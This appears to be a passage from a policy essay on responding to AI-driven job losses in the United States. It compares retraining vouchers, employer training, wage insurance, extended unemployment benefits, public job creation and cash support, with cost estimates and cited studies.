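About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, according to figures Jacobs and Canedy cite. That is only $2,500 per person. Goldman's upper estimate is that AI could displace about 15 million workers.

| If all 15 million needed training | Losses spread over ten years | Losses spread over two years |
|---|---|---|
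| People displaced each year | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Multiple of current voucher places | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Annual cost at $2,500 each | $3.75 billion | $18.75 billion |
| Annual cost at $28,000 each | $42 billion | $210 billion |

Many displaced workers would find jobs without retraining. If only a third needed it, the system would need 2.5 times as many places as it has now in the slow case and 12.5 times as many in the fast one. However, people who lose jobs for other reasons already use those places.

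Vouchers also fund only part of the country's training. Jacobs and Canedy note that the government spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, which help lower-income students pay for college, and many employers train their own staff. Even in the fast case, the cheapest version would therefore cost less than Pell Grants. Money may be a smaller obstacle than finding enough teachers, or enough hospitals to supervise student nurses. A college could plan for a steady rise in students over ten years, but it has less reason to hire staff and build classrooms for a surge that ends after two years.

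Governments could prioritize people who would struggle most to find new work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Another version of their study puts the number at 3.3 million. It also finds that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million most exposed workers have better-than-average prospects of moving to new work. Not all of these people will lose their jobs, but if all 3.3 million needed training, giving each of them a voucher at the current rate would take more than 16 years.

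### Training for a job that AI reaches next

A course pays off only if the new job lasts long enough to make up for the wages lost while studying. Suppose a displaced worker could take a job paying $30,000 a year now, or study for a year without pay and then earn $3,000 a quarter more. The worker would need two and a half years in the new job to earn back the $30,000. If the gain were only $1,000 a quarter, as it was before 2020, that would take seven and a half years.

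The worker needs the new occupation to remain secure for at least three and a half years, including the year of study. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double about ten times in that period. That possibility makes a long course in bookkeeping or web design risky, though it doesn't mean that AI will take over nursing, much of which is physical.

Shorter courses reduce the risk. A two-month course costs the same worker about $5,000 in lost pay, and even a gain of $1,000 a quarter would repay that in 15 months. But jobs that people can learn quickly often pay badly. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of WIOA participants go into low-paid support roles, such as nursing assistant, that offer few chances of promotion.

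AI may also remove some of the usual routes out of those jobs. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* that nearly 11 million workers without four-year degrees are in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and have traditionally led to better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from such jobs to better-paid ones are also highly exposed. A worker might therefore train as an office clerk and find that the better-paid job it used to lead to has gone.

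Learning to work with AI isn't necessarily safer. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues estimated that workers from 25% to 40% of occupations could move into more AI-intensive jobs and earn more. The highest-scoring broad groups were law, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. But the data predate companies' use of today's agents, which can do much more of the work in those fields.

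Even a job that AI can't do may become crowded. If Goldman's 15 million displaced workers chose lorry driving as often as WIOA trainees do, they would add about 240,000 new drivers a year if the displacement took ten years, or 1.2 million a year if it took two. The US has about two million heavy lorry drivers. Imas also considers lorry driving especially vulnerable to automation, so the most popular job for workers displaced by LLMs to retrain for could be exposed to another form of AI.

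A programme can look more successful than it is if its participants take jobs that others would have got. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a large trial of job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France. The researchers randomly varied the share of job seekers who received help in each area. Those who got help found jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Studies that compare trained workers with untrained ones can also overstate the benefit of training, because trained workers may do better even if the number of jobs doesn't grow. Jacobs raises the same doubt about sector-based programmes, which may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

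### Help that doesn't depend on choosing the right job

Governments have other ways to support displaced workers, and some require much less knowledge of what AI will do.

| Response | What someone has to predict | Who could miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Which occupations will last and have vacancies | People who can't afford to study or are close to retirement |
| Training by an employer | Which jobs the employer will still need | People it has already dismissed or never hired |
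| Wage insurance | That other jobs will exist, but not which ones | People who can't find any job |
| Longer unemployment benefits | How long people will need support | Freelancers and people seeking a first job |
| Public job creation | Which services people need | People who can't do the new jobs |
| Cash for everyone | Very little about jobs | Nobody, but people who lose a job get no more than anyone else |

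Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Brookings (2016) presents this as a way to return people to work quickly while reducing their loss of pay.

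Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested the scheme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing people who qualified with people slightly too young to qualify. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers calculated that the scheme paid for itself, because people who returned to work paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits. A national scheme might do less well if AI displaced many people at once, since it can't help people who can't find work.

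Longer unemployment benefits would support people while they looked for work or studied. They might encourage people to wait longer before taking a job, but the effect appears to be small. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (2012) that each extra month of benefits in Germany kept people out of work for about three days longer. The effect was no larger in recessions.

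The bigger problem is that many people don't qualify for these schemes. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers neither pay into them nor receive anything from them. New entrants, whom AI seems to have affected most so far, would usually get nothing either. Edwards (2026) argues that health insurance is the main obstacle to long-term support for people who lose a job in the United States. Many workers get their insurance through an employer, and to keep it after a dismissal, they must also pay the employer's share.

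Training people before they lose their jobs avoids the months without pay. The employer also knows which skills it needs, so there is less guesswork about what to teach. But it has little reason to train people for work elsewhere, so this helps most when it has other jobs to offer. Governments could give workers more time to retrain by subsidising shorter hours. In Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme, firms cut hours instead of staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But that crisis was temporary. If AI has permanently replaced the work, subsidised hours only delay the job loss, unless workers use the time to train for something else.

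None of these measures creates many jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that creating jobs should be the main goal if AI causes large job losses. Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments to use some of the wealth from AI to pay for work in care, education and other services that people need. Full employment would also help workers in other jobs, because employers have to offer better pay when staff can easily leave.

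Sperling points to the job programmes of the 1930s, which President Roosevelt chose even though aides said sending cheques to unemployed people would be cheaper. Research Sperling cites found that participants in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The Corps mainly employed young men during the Depression, so the result may not apply to a 50-year-old claims handler.

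Public jobs would also cost far more than today's training vouchers. A million jobs at $60,000 each, including equipment and supervision, would cost $60 billion a year, 120 times as much, although the public would get useful services in return. Some of the jobs would require training, but a government that funds the jobs can train people for vacancies it knows will exist, which avoids much of the guesswork in ordinary retraining.

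In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that ordinary welfare programmes can deal with unemployment from AI. At any given time, most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or out of work for other reasons, and governments already know how to support them. Technology that raises output also makes that support easier to afford. Responding to proposals for universal payments, Sperling argues that cash can't replace the purpose and social contact people get from work, and that large equal payments to everyone could use up the money needed to create jobs.

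Income support depends least on forecasts. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance go to people after they lose a job, whatever the cause, so spending on them stays low if AI displaces few workers and rises automatically if it displaces many. Tawil similarly argues that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which forecast is right. Cash can also reach people within weeks, while new public services and two-year courses take much longer to set up. If job losses came quickly, governments would probably have to support people's incomes first and expand training only as it became clearer which jobs were available.
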